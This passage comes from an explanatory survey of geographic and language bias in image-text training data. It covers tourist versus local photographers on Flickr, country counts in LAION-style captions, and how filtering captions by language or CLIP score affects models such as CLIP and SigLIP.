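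Other researchers have inferred home locations from the photographs themselves. *Scaling of city attractiveness for foreign visitors through big data* (2015) assigned Flickr users to the country where they had taken the most pictures over the longest period. This method identified a home country for users who had taken almost 80 per cent of the photographs. Scientific American's *Sunday Photoblogging* describes maps by Eric Fischer, who counted people as locals if they had photographed a city over a month or more. Either method might classify a long-term aid worker in Sierra Leone as a local, even if the worker's profile lists a home in another country.

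A different method also suggests that visitors took most of the Flickr photographs in many poorer countries. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) built *REVISE*, a tool that searches image datasets for possible biases, and tried it on pictures from 196 countries in YFCC100M, a collection of about 100 million Flickr photographs and videos. They estimated that visitors had taken most of the pictures in about 47 per cent of those countries, especially in developing regions.

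To judge who took each picture, they checked whether the text with it was in a national language of the country where it was taken. A country with only a few pictures could look dominated by tourists by chance, so their map shows the lower end of a confidence interval instead of the raw share of pictures with foreign-language text. If a country had only three pictures, all with foreign-language text, the lower end would be about 29 per cent under one standard method. With 300 such pictures, it would be about 99 per cent.

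As in Barcelona, language is an imperfect guide to who is local, because a British visitor who writes in English looks local in Sierra Leone, where English is the official language. Profiles don't have this problem. The two collections also differ in licensing, since YFCC100M includes only images licensed for reuse, while about 80 per cent of the images in *Flickr Africa* had all rights reserved. Because the studies agree despite these differences, they are fairly good evidence that visitors take an unusually large share of the Flickr pictures of many African countries, though the exact shares are uncertain.

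A similar pattern appears in the United States, where Johnson and colleagues found that pictures from rural counties were less likely to be taken by locals than pictures from urban ones. Rural areas also had fewer posts per resident, so visitors may take most of the pictures in places where few residents post.

### Whether the pictures look different

If foreigners photograph different things from locals, pictures of African and European countries might differ for that reason alone. Naggita and colleagues paid crowd workers to answer six yes-or-no questions about each of the 16,000 sampled images. They had three people label each image and used the majority answer.

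| Share of sampled images | African countries | European countries |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 78% | 79% |
| In a public place | 90% | 90% |
| In a natural setting | 64% | 63% |
| Real photograph, not artwork | 93% | 92% |
| Inoffensive | 89% | 89% |
| Contains people | 52% | 33% |

On five of the six questions, the averages were almost identical. The team had asked about nature because they suspected that foreigners took most of the pictures of Africa, but natural settings were about equally common on both continents.

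The exception was people. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Naggita and colleagues reported that people appeared in a larger share of the African country's pictures in every pair. For Sierra Leone the share was 69 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for Switzerland. Foreigners may photograph people more often in Africa than in Europe, or African photographers may take more pictures of family and friends, but the published figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

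The averages also hide some differences between individual countries. Switzerland had a higher share of nature pictures than Sierra Leone, 71 per cent to 61, but in the other three pairs the African country had the higher share.

This comparison is between countries rather than photographers, so it could easily miss a difference between locals and foreigners. Foreigners took 73 per cent of the sampled pictures for Sierra Leone and 41 per cent of those for Switzerland. If 85 per cent of foreigners' pictures and 75 per cent of locals' pictures were outdoors in every country, the outdoor share would be 82.3 per cent for Sierra Leone and 79.1 per cent for Switzerland. The 10-point gap between the groups would shrink to about 3 points between the countries, which ordinary differences between them, such as the weather, could hide.

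Naggita and colleagues suggest that the pictures may be similar because people from similar backgrounds took many of them in both places. A German tourist might photograph mountains in Lesotho and Slovenia in much the same way. If so, the similarity reflects who uses Flickr, and pictures by people who live in Lesotho could still look quite different.

Wang and colleagues used language and tags, the keywords users add to their pictures, to classify the images in YFCC100M as taken by tourists, taken by locals or unknown. They then used automatic image analysis to compare how tourists and locals portrayed a country, and found no notable differences.

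To look for such differences, the tool usually converts each picture into numbers with a neural network trained to recognise scenes, then tests whether a simple classifier can tell the groups apart. If the classifier does no better with the true labels than with randomly shuffled ones, the tool has found no difference. Wang and colleagues report no accuracy figures for the tourist-local comparison, so a small difference might have gone unnoticed. They also call their method of separating tourists from locals an imperfect proxy, and mistakes in the labels would make the groups look more alike.

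### What broad categories can miss

These results count against the idea that foreigners photograph only African wilderness while locals photograph only homes and offices. A contrast that strong should have appeared in the crowd workers' answers or the tests on YFCC100M. But a geographic stereotype can consist of something much more specific, such as one dish or waterfall.

Six yes-or-no questions can sort pictures into at most 64 groups. A picture of Victoria Falls and one of Lake Geneva would probably get the same six answers, although a model could learn to associate the first with Zimbabwe and the second with Switzerland. A tagine in a Marrakesh restaurant and a plate of chips in a school canteen would also be hard to tell apart, since both are real, inoffensive pictures taken indoors in a public place.

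Studies with finer categories do find differences between tourists and locals. *Using social media user attributes to understand human–environment interactions at urban parks* compared photographs by 4,674 park users. Locals took more pictures of recreation, wildlife and views of water and sky, while tourists took more of the city, nightlife, plants and flowers. Nearly all of these subjects would count as outdoors and public. A Korean study of Flickr photographs, *합성곱신경망을 활용한 SNS 사진 분류* (2021), found that residents photographed food and cityscapes in a wider variety of places than tourists did. Gomez and colleagues also found differences in Barcelona when they searched for particular subjects, such as "food" and "market".

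Wang and colleagues' results show why it helps to compare pictures of one subject at a time. Among pictures tagged "dish", their classifier picked out those from Eastern Asia, which mostly showed food. Elsewhere the tag more often referred to a plate or a satellite dish. A difference like this could go unnoticed in a comparison of all pictures, which would also include beaches, buildings and family portraits.

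They also compared how often each tag appeared in one country with how often it appeared in all the others, a ratio much like lift. "Mosque" was 30 times as common among the tags for Iran, "wildlife" 86 times as common for Kiribati, and "politics" 20 times as common for Egypt. Some of this reflects the countries themselves, as Iran has more mosques than most. The ratios also combine tourists' and locals' tags, so they don't show which group was responsible. But they show that words can be strongly tied to a country in the same collection where automatic analysis found no notable difference between tourists' and locals' pictures.

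## Which countries appear in the captions of Re-LAION and similar corpora

LAION's captions come without coordinates or user profiles, so researchers have to infer the country from the text. Basu and colleagues did this for three English collections: the English part of Re-LAION, DataComp-1B, and Conceptual 12M (CC12M), a Google collection of about 12 million pairs. On average across the three, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada account for 48 per cent of the captions the team could assign to a country.

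### How the team found the country

The team chose 20 common things: house, apartment, bedroom, kitchen, toilet, living room, office, hotel, shop, mountain, hill, lake, beach, island, valley, car, road, jewellery, wedding dress and flag. For each one, they took from each collection up to a million captions containing the word. They avoided broad categories such as food and festivals, which take different forms in different cultures. Avoiding them makes countries easier to compare but leaves out some of the subjects most likely to attract stereotypes.

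Matching captions against a list of place names causes many errors. "Buffalo" can be a city or an animal, and there is a Cambridge in both England and the United States. The team therefore used a method with three steps, which they call extract-retrieve-predict:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, extracts the place name from the caption, or answers that there is none.
2. A program looks up the ten closest matches in GeoNames, a database of places and the countries they belong to.
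3. The model reads the caption again alongside these matches and names the country.

The model was instructed not to guess, and to name no country if the caption mentioned only a continent or a vague region such as the Caribbean. A caption is location-specified if it has enough information to assign it to a country.

The team checked the method on 5,000 LAION captions that they had labelled by hand. Of the method's answers, 91 per cent were right (its precision), and it found 93 per cent of the right answers (its recall). Simple text matching was almost as precise, but its recall was only 28 per cent. The method did about as well on 1,665 Wikipedia sentences about places in ten countries with small economies, including Botswana, Yemen and Tajikistan. Poorer countries are therefore unlikely to score low merely because the model fails to recognise their towns, although Wikipedia sentences are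 tidier than most alt-text.

A picture with "house" in its caption may show the people who live there instead of the house. To remove such pairs, the team chose around 600 pictures from many regions for each of the 20 things and paid crowd workers to say whether the thing was visible. Of 526 pictures with "kitchen" in the caption, only 172 showed a kitchen, whereas 507 of 577 "apartment" pictures showed an apartment. The team then trained a classifier on these answers. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.88, compared with 0.69 for CLIP without the extra training.

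### Captions that name no place

In Re-LAION, 55.1 per cent of the sampled captions did not identify a country, compared with 57.6 per cent in DataComp-1B and 58.0 per cent in CC12M. These percentages depend on which things the team chose, because people name a place far more often when captioning some things than others.

| Word in the caption | Re-LAION captions that identify no country |
|---|---|
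| toilet | 87.9% |
| living room | 84.8% |
| kitchen | 83.0% |
| car | 66.8% |
| road | 41.3% |
| house | 37.1% |
| hotel | 16.8% |
| island | 12.8% |

The high percentage for kitchens fits the idea that people leave out what seems ordinary to them. But it also reflects the purpose of the captions, because someone advertising a hotel has to say where it is, while a shop selling kitchen taps may deliver anywhere and has less reason to name a place.

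Advertising also gives locals a reason to name places. Basu and colleagues' examples of location-specified captions include "Car on Rent in Vadodara with Driver", "Kitchen Countertop Suppliers Calgary" and "Four Bedroom House In Ntinda For Rent". Ntinda is a suburb of Kampala, Uganda. A local agent looking for tenants probably wrote that caption, and the picture probably shows an ordinary house rather than a tourist sight. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how common such captions are.

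All the country shares below come from the minority of captions that name a place. If Americans leave out the location more often than others do, the true American share is higher than the measured one. The pictures are little help in finding the missing locations. The team compared the countries named in captions with the predictions of GeoCLIP, a program that estimates where a photograph was taken. The two matched for 60 per cent of photographs of hills, but for only 19 per cent of photographs of toilets.

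### Shares by continent and language

Fifteen countries account for 77.2 per cent of the captions in Re-LAION that specify a location, and 12 of the top 15 are the same in all three English collections. Africa accounts for an average of 3.8 per cent of the captions across the three collections, and South America for 1.8 per cent.

The team also machine-translated Spanish, Greek, Japanese and Hindi captions from Re-LAION's multilingual part into English, then searched them for mentions of places.

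| Share of location-specified captions | North America | Europe | Asia | Oceania | Africa | South America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-LAION, English | 42.8% | 30.8% | 16.7% | 4.4% | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| DataComp-1B | 33.6% | 39.2% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| CC12M | 36.9% | 28.6% | 22.0% | 6.8% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Re-LAION, Spanish | 18.0% | 40.9% | 11.0% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 26.4% |
| Re-LAION, Greek | 20.2% | 47.4% | 21.6% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
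| Re-LAION, Japanese | 14.7% | 10.3% | 70.4% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Re-LAION, Hindi | 2.8% | 3.0% | 92.6% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Captions in each language mostly describe places where people speak it. South America's share is about 16 times as high in Spanish captions as in English ones, so a model trained only on English captions misses most of this material. None of the four languages raises Africa's share, but none is widely spoken there. French, Arabic or Swahili captions might give a different result. The Hindi figures are less reliable than the rest because only five of the 20 things had enough captions to analyse.

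In the English part of Re-LAION, continents' shares of the pictures differ widely between subjects. Europe has 61 per cent of the houses, North America has 69 per cent of the valleys, and Asia has the largest share of the jewellery. Africa's share is highest for flags, at 6.4 per cent, and mountains, at 5.7 per cent. It falls to 2.0 per cent for offices, 1.8 per cent for toilets and 1.7 per cent for kitchens, and is lowest for lakes. The team found 30,818 pictures of American kitchens and 144 of Moroccan ones, a ratio of 214 to 1. For many African countries, then, the corpus gives a model few pictures of any kind, and especially few of ordinary rooms.

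Some of this inequality might reflect real differences between countries. Landlocked countries, for example, have few beaches. Basu and colleagues therefore compared captions with real-world statistics for eight of the things. They called a country overrepresented if its share of captions was at least 1.5 times its real-world share, and underrepresented if it was less than two-thirds of that share. On average, 34 per cent of countries were underrepresented and 32 per cent overrepresented. The United States was consistently overrepresented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often underrepresented.

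Some of the statistics are crude proxies. The number of households is a reasonable guide to the number of houses, but the team estimated beaches from length of coastline, which includes Canada's Arctic shore, and mountains from average elevation. For jewellery they used exports, which reflect where the factories are more than who wears it.

### Why other counts give the United States a smaller share

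Two other teams counted countries in captions and got quite different results for the United States. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) searched the captions of the roughly 376 million pairs they could still download for country names and the matching adjectives, such as "France" and "French". China came first with 1.78 million captions, followed by France with 1.71 million, the United States with 1.67 million and India with 1.59 million.

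Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, examined DataComp-1B, CC12M, WIT (from Wikipedia), RedCaps (from Reddit) and COYO-700M (from Common Crawl). They used a fixed list of country names, adjectives and a limited number of cities. For each caption, they gave a country four points for each name, three for each adjective and two for each city, then assigned the caption to the country with the most points.

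| Count | What identifies a country | Result for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | Any place that the language model can assign to a country | One of the two most frequent countries in all three collections, with the United Kingdom |
| Girrbach and colleagues | Country names and adjectives | Third in LAION-400M, behind China and France |
| Nayeem and Rafiei | Country names, adjectives and 294 city entries | First in four collections, with 13.6 to 21.2% of captions, and second in CC12M, with 10.0% |

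The gap is large even within one collection. In DataComp-1B, Basu and colleagues gave North America 33.6 per cent of captions, while Nayeem and Rafiei gave the United States 13.6 per cent. Canada and Mexico account for some of the difference, but much of it probably arises because people often name American places without naming the country, as in "Dayton, Ohio". Basu and colleagues told their model to count American states and cities as the United States. Girrbach and colleagues looked for country names and adjectives, so they would miss "Dayton, Ohio". Nayeem and Rafiei's list includes cities such as New York, but states aren't among its three types of entry.

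Suppose 1,000 captions describe places in the United States and 1,000 describe places elsewhere. If 150 of the American captions and 700 of the others name the country, the United States would account for 18 per cent of the matches in a search for country names, despite having half the captions. Counts that rely on country names should similarly underrepresent any country whose captions are mostly written by residents for other residents, and favour places described for outsiders.

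The choice of captions also affects which countries appear most often. Basu and colleagues' 20 words bring in many property and travel listings, while the other two teams did not restrict captions by subject. Searches for names also match words that have little to do with a country, such as "china" meaning porcelain or "French" in "French door". Only 24 per cent of the pictures that Girrbach and colleagues matched to China contained a person whose gender their classifier could label, compared with 36 per cent for the United States, perhaps because many of the Chinese ones show products. When they counted only pictures with such a person, the United States rose to first place and China fell to fourth.

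*An image speaks a thousand words, but can everyone listen?* (2024) takes a fourth approach, ignoring captions and sorting LAION's images by the country code in their web addresses, such as ".jp" for Japan. This suits the paper's aim of finding locally relevant pictures, but the code identifies the website's country rather than the place in the photograph. A Japanese travel blog's pictures of Morocco would count as Japanese. Many sites also use ".com", which identifies no country. Combining web addresses with captions could directly test who describes Morocco by showing how many of the pictures captioned "Morocco" come from Moroccan websites.

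### Iceland's first place in CC12M

Iceland, with fewer than 400,000 people, came first in Nayeem and Rafiei's count for CC12M, with 10.2 per cent of captions, ahead of the United States with 10.0 per cent. They suggest that repeated websites or clusters of similar content could be responsible. A small sample would make this more likely, because one website with a lot of Icelandic scenery could then change the ranking. They counted only two captions each for Denmark and Iran in CC12M, and two each for Canada, China, Germany and India in RedCaps.

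Another possible explanation is their list of names, which includes country names in ten languages. The German name for Iceland is "Island", and the paper describes a filter for ambiguous city names but not one for country names. If "Island" stayed on the list, every English caption with the word "island" would score four points for Iceland. A caption about a "Greek island" would be assigned to Iceland, because the adjective "Greek" scores only three. This mistake would affect all five collections, so it doesn't explain why Iceland leads only in CC12M, unless captions there mention islands more often.

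In either case, Iceland's position is probably an artefact. Basu and colleagues, who used context to assign places, found that the United States and the United Kingdom appeared most often in the same collection.

### Economic size and tourist arrivals

The exact shares differ among the three counts, but in two of them countries with larger economies appear more often. Basu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.84 between a country's frequency in Re-LAION and its nominal gross domestic product (GDP), where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.81 for DataComp-1B and 0.82 for CC12M. Houses were an exception, with a correlation of only 0.28.

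How often a country appears in captions depends more on the total size of its economy than on how rich its people are. In Re-LAION, the correlation between a country's frequency in captions and its GDP per person was only 0.22, and the correlation with population was 0.26. India appears often despite its low average income because its economy is large. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but only about 3 per cent of its GDP, which is close to its 3.8 per cent share of captions.

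Nayeem and Rafiei compared GDP with other predictors, including the number of international tourists who arrive in each country. For each collection, they fitted the line

log₁₀ d = α + β log₁₀ g + error

where d is a country's share of the captions and g its share of GDP, and then replaced g with the other predictors. R² is the proportion of the variation in log d that the line accounts for.

| Predictor | Average R² over five collections |
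|---|---|
| GDP share | 0.614 |
| Tourist arrivals | 0.347 |
| Population share | 0.252 |
| GDP per person | 0.210 |
| Percentage of people online | 0.111 |
| GDP share and tourist arrivals together | 0.630 |

Tourist arrivals are the second-best predictor on their own, but adding them to GDP improves the prediction only slightly, from 0.614 to 0.630. This gives little support to the idea that tourists write most of the captions that name places. If they did, popular destinations should appear more often than their GDP predicts. GDP probably works better because large economies have more businesses, news organisations and property websites that publish captions about nearby places.

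The test could miss an effect of tourism, though. Much of the tourism data is from 2019 or 2020, and arrivals collapsed in 2020 because of the pandemic. Nayeem and Rafiei also excluded countries with fewer than a million people, partly because some of these attract exceptional numbers of tourists for the size of their economies. That removes places like the Maldives, where an effect of tourism would be easiest to see. Arrivals also include cross-border shoppers and business travellers, who may never post a photograph.

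More importantly, the test concerns how often a country appears, and tourists could still strongly influence the content of its captions. Foreigners can take most of a country's pictures even when few of them visit. Sierra Leone has few visitors and few captions, but foreigners took about 81 per cent of its geotagged pictures in the Flickr study because residents posted even fewer pictures.

Countries' shares of the captions vary by language but still correlate with GDP. In a separate test, Nayeem and Rafiei took equal numbers of French, German, Spanish and Japanese entries from WIT. The United States' share fell from 20.0 per cent in English to 8.5 per cent in the other languages combined. The rank correlation with GDP was still 0.74, and the ten largest economies accounted for more than half of the captions.

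### How varied the pictures of each country are

To find out whether frequent countries also have more varied pictures, Basu and colleagues used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a collection contains. A program compares the CLIP encodings of every pair of pictures and records their similarities in a table. The score is

Vendi = exp( −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ )

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table after dividing it by the number of pictures. They add up to 1, and if the pictures fall into completely separate groups of identical ones, each λ is simply one group's share of the total.

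A hundred copies of one picture would score 1, and a hundred pictures with nothing in common would score 100. Fifty copies each of two unrelated pictures would score 2, but 90 copies of one and 10 of the other would score only 1.4. The score falls when one kind of picture dominates, even if other kinds are present.

The team calculated the score for each pairing of subject and country with more than 100 pictures. In Re-LAION, shops had the highest average, at about 16, and kitchens and bedrooms had the lowest, at 4.6. Countries with more pictures tended to have more varied ones, but the rank correlation averaged only 0.54, ranging from 0.93 for valleys to 0.25 for apartments.

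Roads in Norway and Mexico illustrate the exceptions. The sample had 715 pictures of Norwegian roads, with a score of 8.8, and 274 of Mexican roads, with a score of 14.0. Norway had more than twice as many pictures, but they were less varied. They mostly show roads through different landscapes, and their captions mention mountains, scenic views and bridges. The Mexican pictures show more people and cars, and their captions often mention the police, the state and migrants.

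The Vendi score measures how many kinds of picture there are, not whether they are typical, so Mexico's higher score does not mean that its pictures give a fairer impression. Captions about police and migrants probably come from news stories, which have their own reporting bias, and a varied collection can still leave out the kinds of streets where most people live.

### No count of foods or objects by country

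The example of roads in Norway and Mexico covers only two countries and one subject. There appears to be no published count of the foods or objects that occur most often with each country in LAION's captions. Nobody has reported, for example, what percentage of the captions that name Morocco also mention a tagine, or how the lift of "tagine" compares with that of "bus stop".

*CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) already provides a list of items to search for. It takes 300 cultural items from 64 countries, including 50 foods, from data published by Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, and uses them to test how well image generators depict each one. A count based on this list would have to record both how often each item appears and how often it appears together with its country's name.

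Girrbach and colleagues calculated pointwise mutual information for groups of people instead of countries. They used a classifier to label the apparent gender and ethnicity of people in LAION-400M's pictures, had another model describe each person, and looked for topics that were unusually common in the descriptions of each group. These topics included markets, fruit and vegetables, and Buddhism for people labelled Southeast Asian, and Islam, weapons and the military for people labelled Middle Eastern. For people labelled white, they included pregnancy, flowers and ageing, which have no particular link to any region. This resembles markedness, in which one group stands for people in general and the others for their regions. But because a model wrote the descriptions, the results reflect what the pictures contain and how the model describes it, not what people wrote in the alt-text.

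The missing count would not be especially difficult to make. Basu and colleagues have published their samples with a country assigned to each caption, so other researchers could look for the objects that appear beside "house" or "road" in different countries. To study food, they would first have to assign countries to a new set of captions.

### Pictures generated by Stable Diffusion v1.3

Basu and colleagues also tested whether a model trained on these captions produces pictures as varied as the real ones in the corpus. They chose Stable Diffusion v1.3 because its training data came entirely from the English part of LAION. For each thing and country, they generated 250 pictures with prompts such as "photo of a car in India". They compared these only with real pictures that had short captions, because the prompts were short.

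On average, the real pictures had Vendi scores 2.7 times as high as those of the generated pictures. The team suggests this is because web photographs show things in many different settings, while the generated pictures are often close-ups.

Two further measures are realism, the share of generated pictures that are close to some real picture in CLIP-style encodings, and coverage, the share of real pictures that are close to some generated one. A model that produced the same convincing photograph 250 times would have perfect realism and almost no coverage. Stable Diffusion had moderate to high realism and almost no coverage for every continent.

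Coverage was so low everywhere that it is not in itself evidence of bias against particular countries. The prompts named only a thing and a country, while even short captions often include other details. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the gap. Classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates whatever is distinctive about a prompt, would also make the pictures more alike.

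Varied pictures also don't always mean that a model depicts a country accurately. Generated pictures of kitchens scored 1.7 for variety for the United States and 2.5 for Morocco, although the corpus had far more pictures of American kitchens. The American pictures looked much the same, while Morocco's higher score came partly from mistakes, such as pictures that were set outdoors or had no kitchen in them.

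Generated images of cars in India are better evidence of a stereotype. The cars tended to be old and dilapidated, while those in real pictures varied widely. The contrast was much weaker for the United States. India is one of the most frequent countries in the corpus, so a lack of captions is unlikely to explain the difference. Basu and colleagues base the comparison on looking at examples and don't report how many cars of each type they found.

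Guidance could lead a model trained on varied pictures of a country to produce mostly one kind, even if that kind was a minority in the training data. Suppose 10 per cent of the cars in pictures captioned "India" are old, compared with 2 per cent in the whole corpus, which gives old cars a lift of 5. Under the idealised formula for guidance, old cars would make up 10 per cent of the generated pictures at a scale of 1, 38 per cent at a scale of 2, and 77 per cent at a scale of 3. These figures are invented, and Basu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

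## What happens when captions not in English are removed

Stable Diffusion v1.3 and the original CLIP were trained only on English captions. Only about a third of the captions in a raw web crawl are in English, so removing the rest discards most of the available pictures. It probably also changes who describes each country, since people in places like Morocco or Brazil mostly write in other languages.

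### Filtering by language and by CLIP score

Some developers deliberately remove captions that are not in English. *TIPS* (2024), which presents an image-text model, started from WebLI, a Google collection introduced in *PaLI* (2022) that has 10 billion images and text in 109 languages. It dropped pairs whose image and text matched poorly, and then every caption that was not in English. The two filters left 116 million pairs, about 1 per cent of the collection.

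Other filters remove these captions as a side effect. DataComp's developers discarded pairs with low CLIP scores, but CLIP was trained on English text, so it can give a low score to a Thai caption that describes its picture accurately. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong and colleagues repeated this filtering on 12.8 million pairs, keeping the 30 per cent with the highest scores, and checked the language of 100,000 captions. English made up 35.5 per cent of these captions, and 48 per cent of the English ones passed the filter. The overall rate of 30 per cent implies that only about 20 per cent of the others passed, which would raise English to about 57 per cent of the filtered data.

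Among the other languages, western European ones such as Spanish, Dutch and French passed most often, and rare languages tended to pass less often than common ones. Pairs from websites with non-Western country codes were also less likely to pass. This gap narrowed when the team looked only at English captions, and some non-Western countries then had high pass rates. Some of the remaining difference could come from how carefully people write alt-text for websites in each country.

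### Who describes a country in English

If few residents of a country write in English, English captions about it probably come from visitors, foreign media and businesses with foreign customers more often than local-language captions do. This is an inference, as nobody appears to have measured it for a web corpus. The Barcelona study supports it, but used language to decide who was a tourist.

The CLIP score may favour some of the same sources. Hong and colleagues found that stock-photo websites had the highest pass rate, 20 percentage points above the next category. Most of the 20 websites with the highest pass rates sold photographs or other goods. Among well-known news sites, those in the United States and the United Kingdom had much higher pass rates than those elsewhere.

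The inference is weaker for countries such as India and Uganda, where many local businesses advertise in English. For other countries, a language filter could have a large effect. Suppose residents write 8,000 captions that name a country, 10 per cent of them in English, and outsiders write 2,000, 60 per cent of them in English. A famous dish appears in 5 per cent of the residents' pictures and 20 per cent of the outsiders'. The CLIP filter passes 48 per cent of English captions and 20 per cent of those in other languages, as above.

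| Invented figures | Residents' captions | Outsiders' captions | Outsiders' share | Pictures with the dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All captions | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 8.0% |
| After filtering by CLIP score | 1,824 | 736 | 29% | 9.3% |
| English captions only | 800 | 1,200 | 60% | 14.0% |

Keeping only English captions turns the outsiders from a minority into a majority, while the CLIP score alone has a much smaller effect.

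### Training on English, global and translated captions

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained models on three versions of WebLI. The first contained only images with English captions, the second contained images with captions in any language, and the third was the second with every caption machine-translated into English. The first and third are both entirely in English, so comparing them shows the effect of the additional images and what people wrote about them, separate from any effect of learning more languages.

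The models were small versions of SigLIP, which is similar to CLIP but scores each image-caption pair separately instead of comparing it with the rest of the batch. Each model processed 10 billion pairs during training. The team trained three models on each version of the dataset to check that the differences were not due to chance.

They then asked the models to identify what was in a picture. The model scores the picture against the name of every possible answer and picks the highest. Four of the tests had geographically diverse pictures:

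- Dollar Street contains household items from homes in 63 countries, along with each household's monthly income.
- GeoDE contains common objects that crowd workers photographed in six regions of the world.
- The landmark test has 1,542 pictures of 884 landmarks in 84 countries.
- MaRVL contains concepts and pictures chosen by native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish.

The team compared these with ImageNet and COCO, two standard tests whose pictures come mostly from a few Western countries.

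| Accuracy | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GeoDE | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Landmarks | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| MaRVL | 68.3% | 69.1% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| COCO, finding the caption for an image | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |

Training on the translated captions gave better results than training on the English ones on all four diverse tests, but only the gain on landmarks was more than 2 points. The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for Toronto's CN Tower, and the cathedral in São Paulo for a basilica in Montreal. Training on captions in their original languages helped less, partly because the tests use English names.

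On Dollar Street, translated captions improved accuracy for pictures from Africa and South America and reduced it for North America and Europe. The English-only model identified 62.4 per cent of the items from the richest homes but 29.9 per cent of those from the poorest, where households had less than $200 a month. Translated captions reduced this gap from 32.5 to 27.4 percentage points. On MaRVL, accuracy rose for the Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin pictures but stayed about the same for the Swahili and Tamil ones.

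The differences were larger when Pouget and colleagues tested how well the models' image encodings distinguish countries. They trained a simple classifier on up to 25 pictures from each country and used it to predict where other pictures came from. On GeoDE, it was right 23.2 per cent of the time with encodings from the English-only model and 37.1 per cent with those from the model trained on all languages.

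Another collection, XM3600, has 100 photographs for each of 36 languages, captioned by native speakers. The three kinds of model matched these photographs with English captions about equally well. Pouget and colleagues looked through the photographs and concluded that tourists had probably taken most of those from non-Western countries. Of the 100 pictures from the Arab world, 12 showed cars. A test made from tourists' photographs may not show what a model loses by learning mostly from similar photographs.

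### A short final stage on English captions

Pouget and colleagues also tried switching datasets partway through training, to see whether a model could do well on both kinds of test.

| Training data | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.8% | 70.4% |
| Translated only | 49.5% | 68.2% |
| Translated, then English for the last sixth | 45.9% | 70.3% |
| English, then translated for the last sixth | 46.2% | 68.5% |
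| Mixed throughout, five parts English to one part translated | 46.4% | 70.3% |

A model trained first on global data and then on English captions did as well on ImageNet as one trained only on English captions, and scored 2 points higher on landmarks. Pouget and colleagues recommend this approach because it doesn't lower scores on standard tests. But the final stage also removed nearly two-thirds of the gain on landmarks from the translated captions, so what a model learns last seems to matter a great deal.

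Mixing the data throughout worked about as well, but it requires training a new model, while a short final stage can use an existing one.

### Translating captions before filtering them

In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024), Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues tested whether captions in other languages would survive filtering if they were translated into English. They took 128 million pairs from DataComp's raw data and translated all the captions with a program that covers 200 languages. A filtering model similar to CLIP then selected the 20 per cent of pairs whose image and caption matched best, once using the original captions and once using the translations.

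With the original captions, the filter selected 14.9 million pairs with English captions and 10.7 million with captions in other languages. With the translations, it selected 11.0 million and 14.6 million, so the share from other languages rose from 42 to 57 per cent. Their share of the raw data was higher still, at over two-thirds. Based on these figures, about 28 per cent of the English captions passed after translation, compared with 17 per cent of the others.

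Translation errors may explain part of the remaining difference. The translation program misidentified one online shop's Romanian listing as Catalan and turned a double bed into a "bedroom floor" described as "married". To check translation quality, the team translated captions back into their original languages and compared the results with the originals. The results were good for Bengali and Russian but poor for Marathi and Latvian.

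The team then trained CLIP models on the selected pairs.

| Training data | Pairs | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original captions, filtered | 25.6 million | 31.6% | 68.8% | 35.0% |
| The same pairs, translated after filtering | 25.6 million | 30.4% | 66.8% | 33.1% |
| English captions only, filtered | 16.0 million | 28.3% | 66.6% | 32.7% |
| Translated captions, filtered | 25.6 million | 32.9% | 70.9% | 35.9% |
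| Both filtered sets together | 51.2 million | 33.6% | 72.5% | 36.1% |

Translating the captions after filtering made the results worse, so the improvement came from selecting different pairs. The two filtered sets had only about two-thirds of their pictures in common. The additional pictures also differed in content, and a simple classifier correctly identified whether a picture had come with an English caption 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

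In a comparison that kept the best 30 per cent of pairs, translation improved accuracy on GeoDE by 4.2 per cent on average and by 5.5 per cent for Africa, the largest gain of any region. Europe had the second-largest gain. Nguyen and colleagues found the African result surprising because few of the captions were in African languages. Africans may have written some of the additional captions in French or Portuguese, but the gain could also come from training on images of a wider range of stoves and chairs from anywhere, so it does not show that more Africans described the objects.

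Adding captions in other languages improved ImageNet results for Nguyen and colleagues but worsened them for Pouget and colleagues. The amount of English data probably explains much of the difference. Nguyen and colleagues had only about 40 million English pairs before filtering, so their English-only model trained on the same pictures many times. Pouget and colleagues used WebLI, which has far more English pairs, so adding other languages mainly replaced pictures that suited ImageNet with ones that suited it less.

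### The case for filtering

Much alt-text has little to do with its picture, and training on it wastes computing time. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the best 40 per cent of the original pairs instead of the best 20, their model's accuracy fell from 31.6 to 26.7 per cent on ImageNet, and from 68.8 to 66.9 per cent in the GeoDE region where it did worst. So some filtering can help with pictures from poorer regions too.

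A small model may also lack the capacity to learn many languages. *Meta CLIP 2* used about 2 billion English pairs and 3 billion in other languages. According to a presentation of the work, adding the other languages reduced English accuracy in all but the largest model. *Meta CLIP 2* reports that in the largest model, worldwide data improved ImageNet accuracy by 0.8 per cent over English data alone. The loss of English accuracy is therefore a reason to filter by language only if the model is small.

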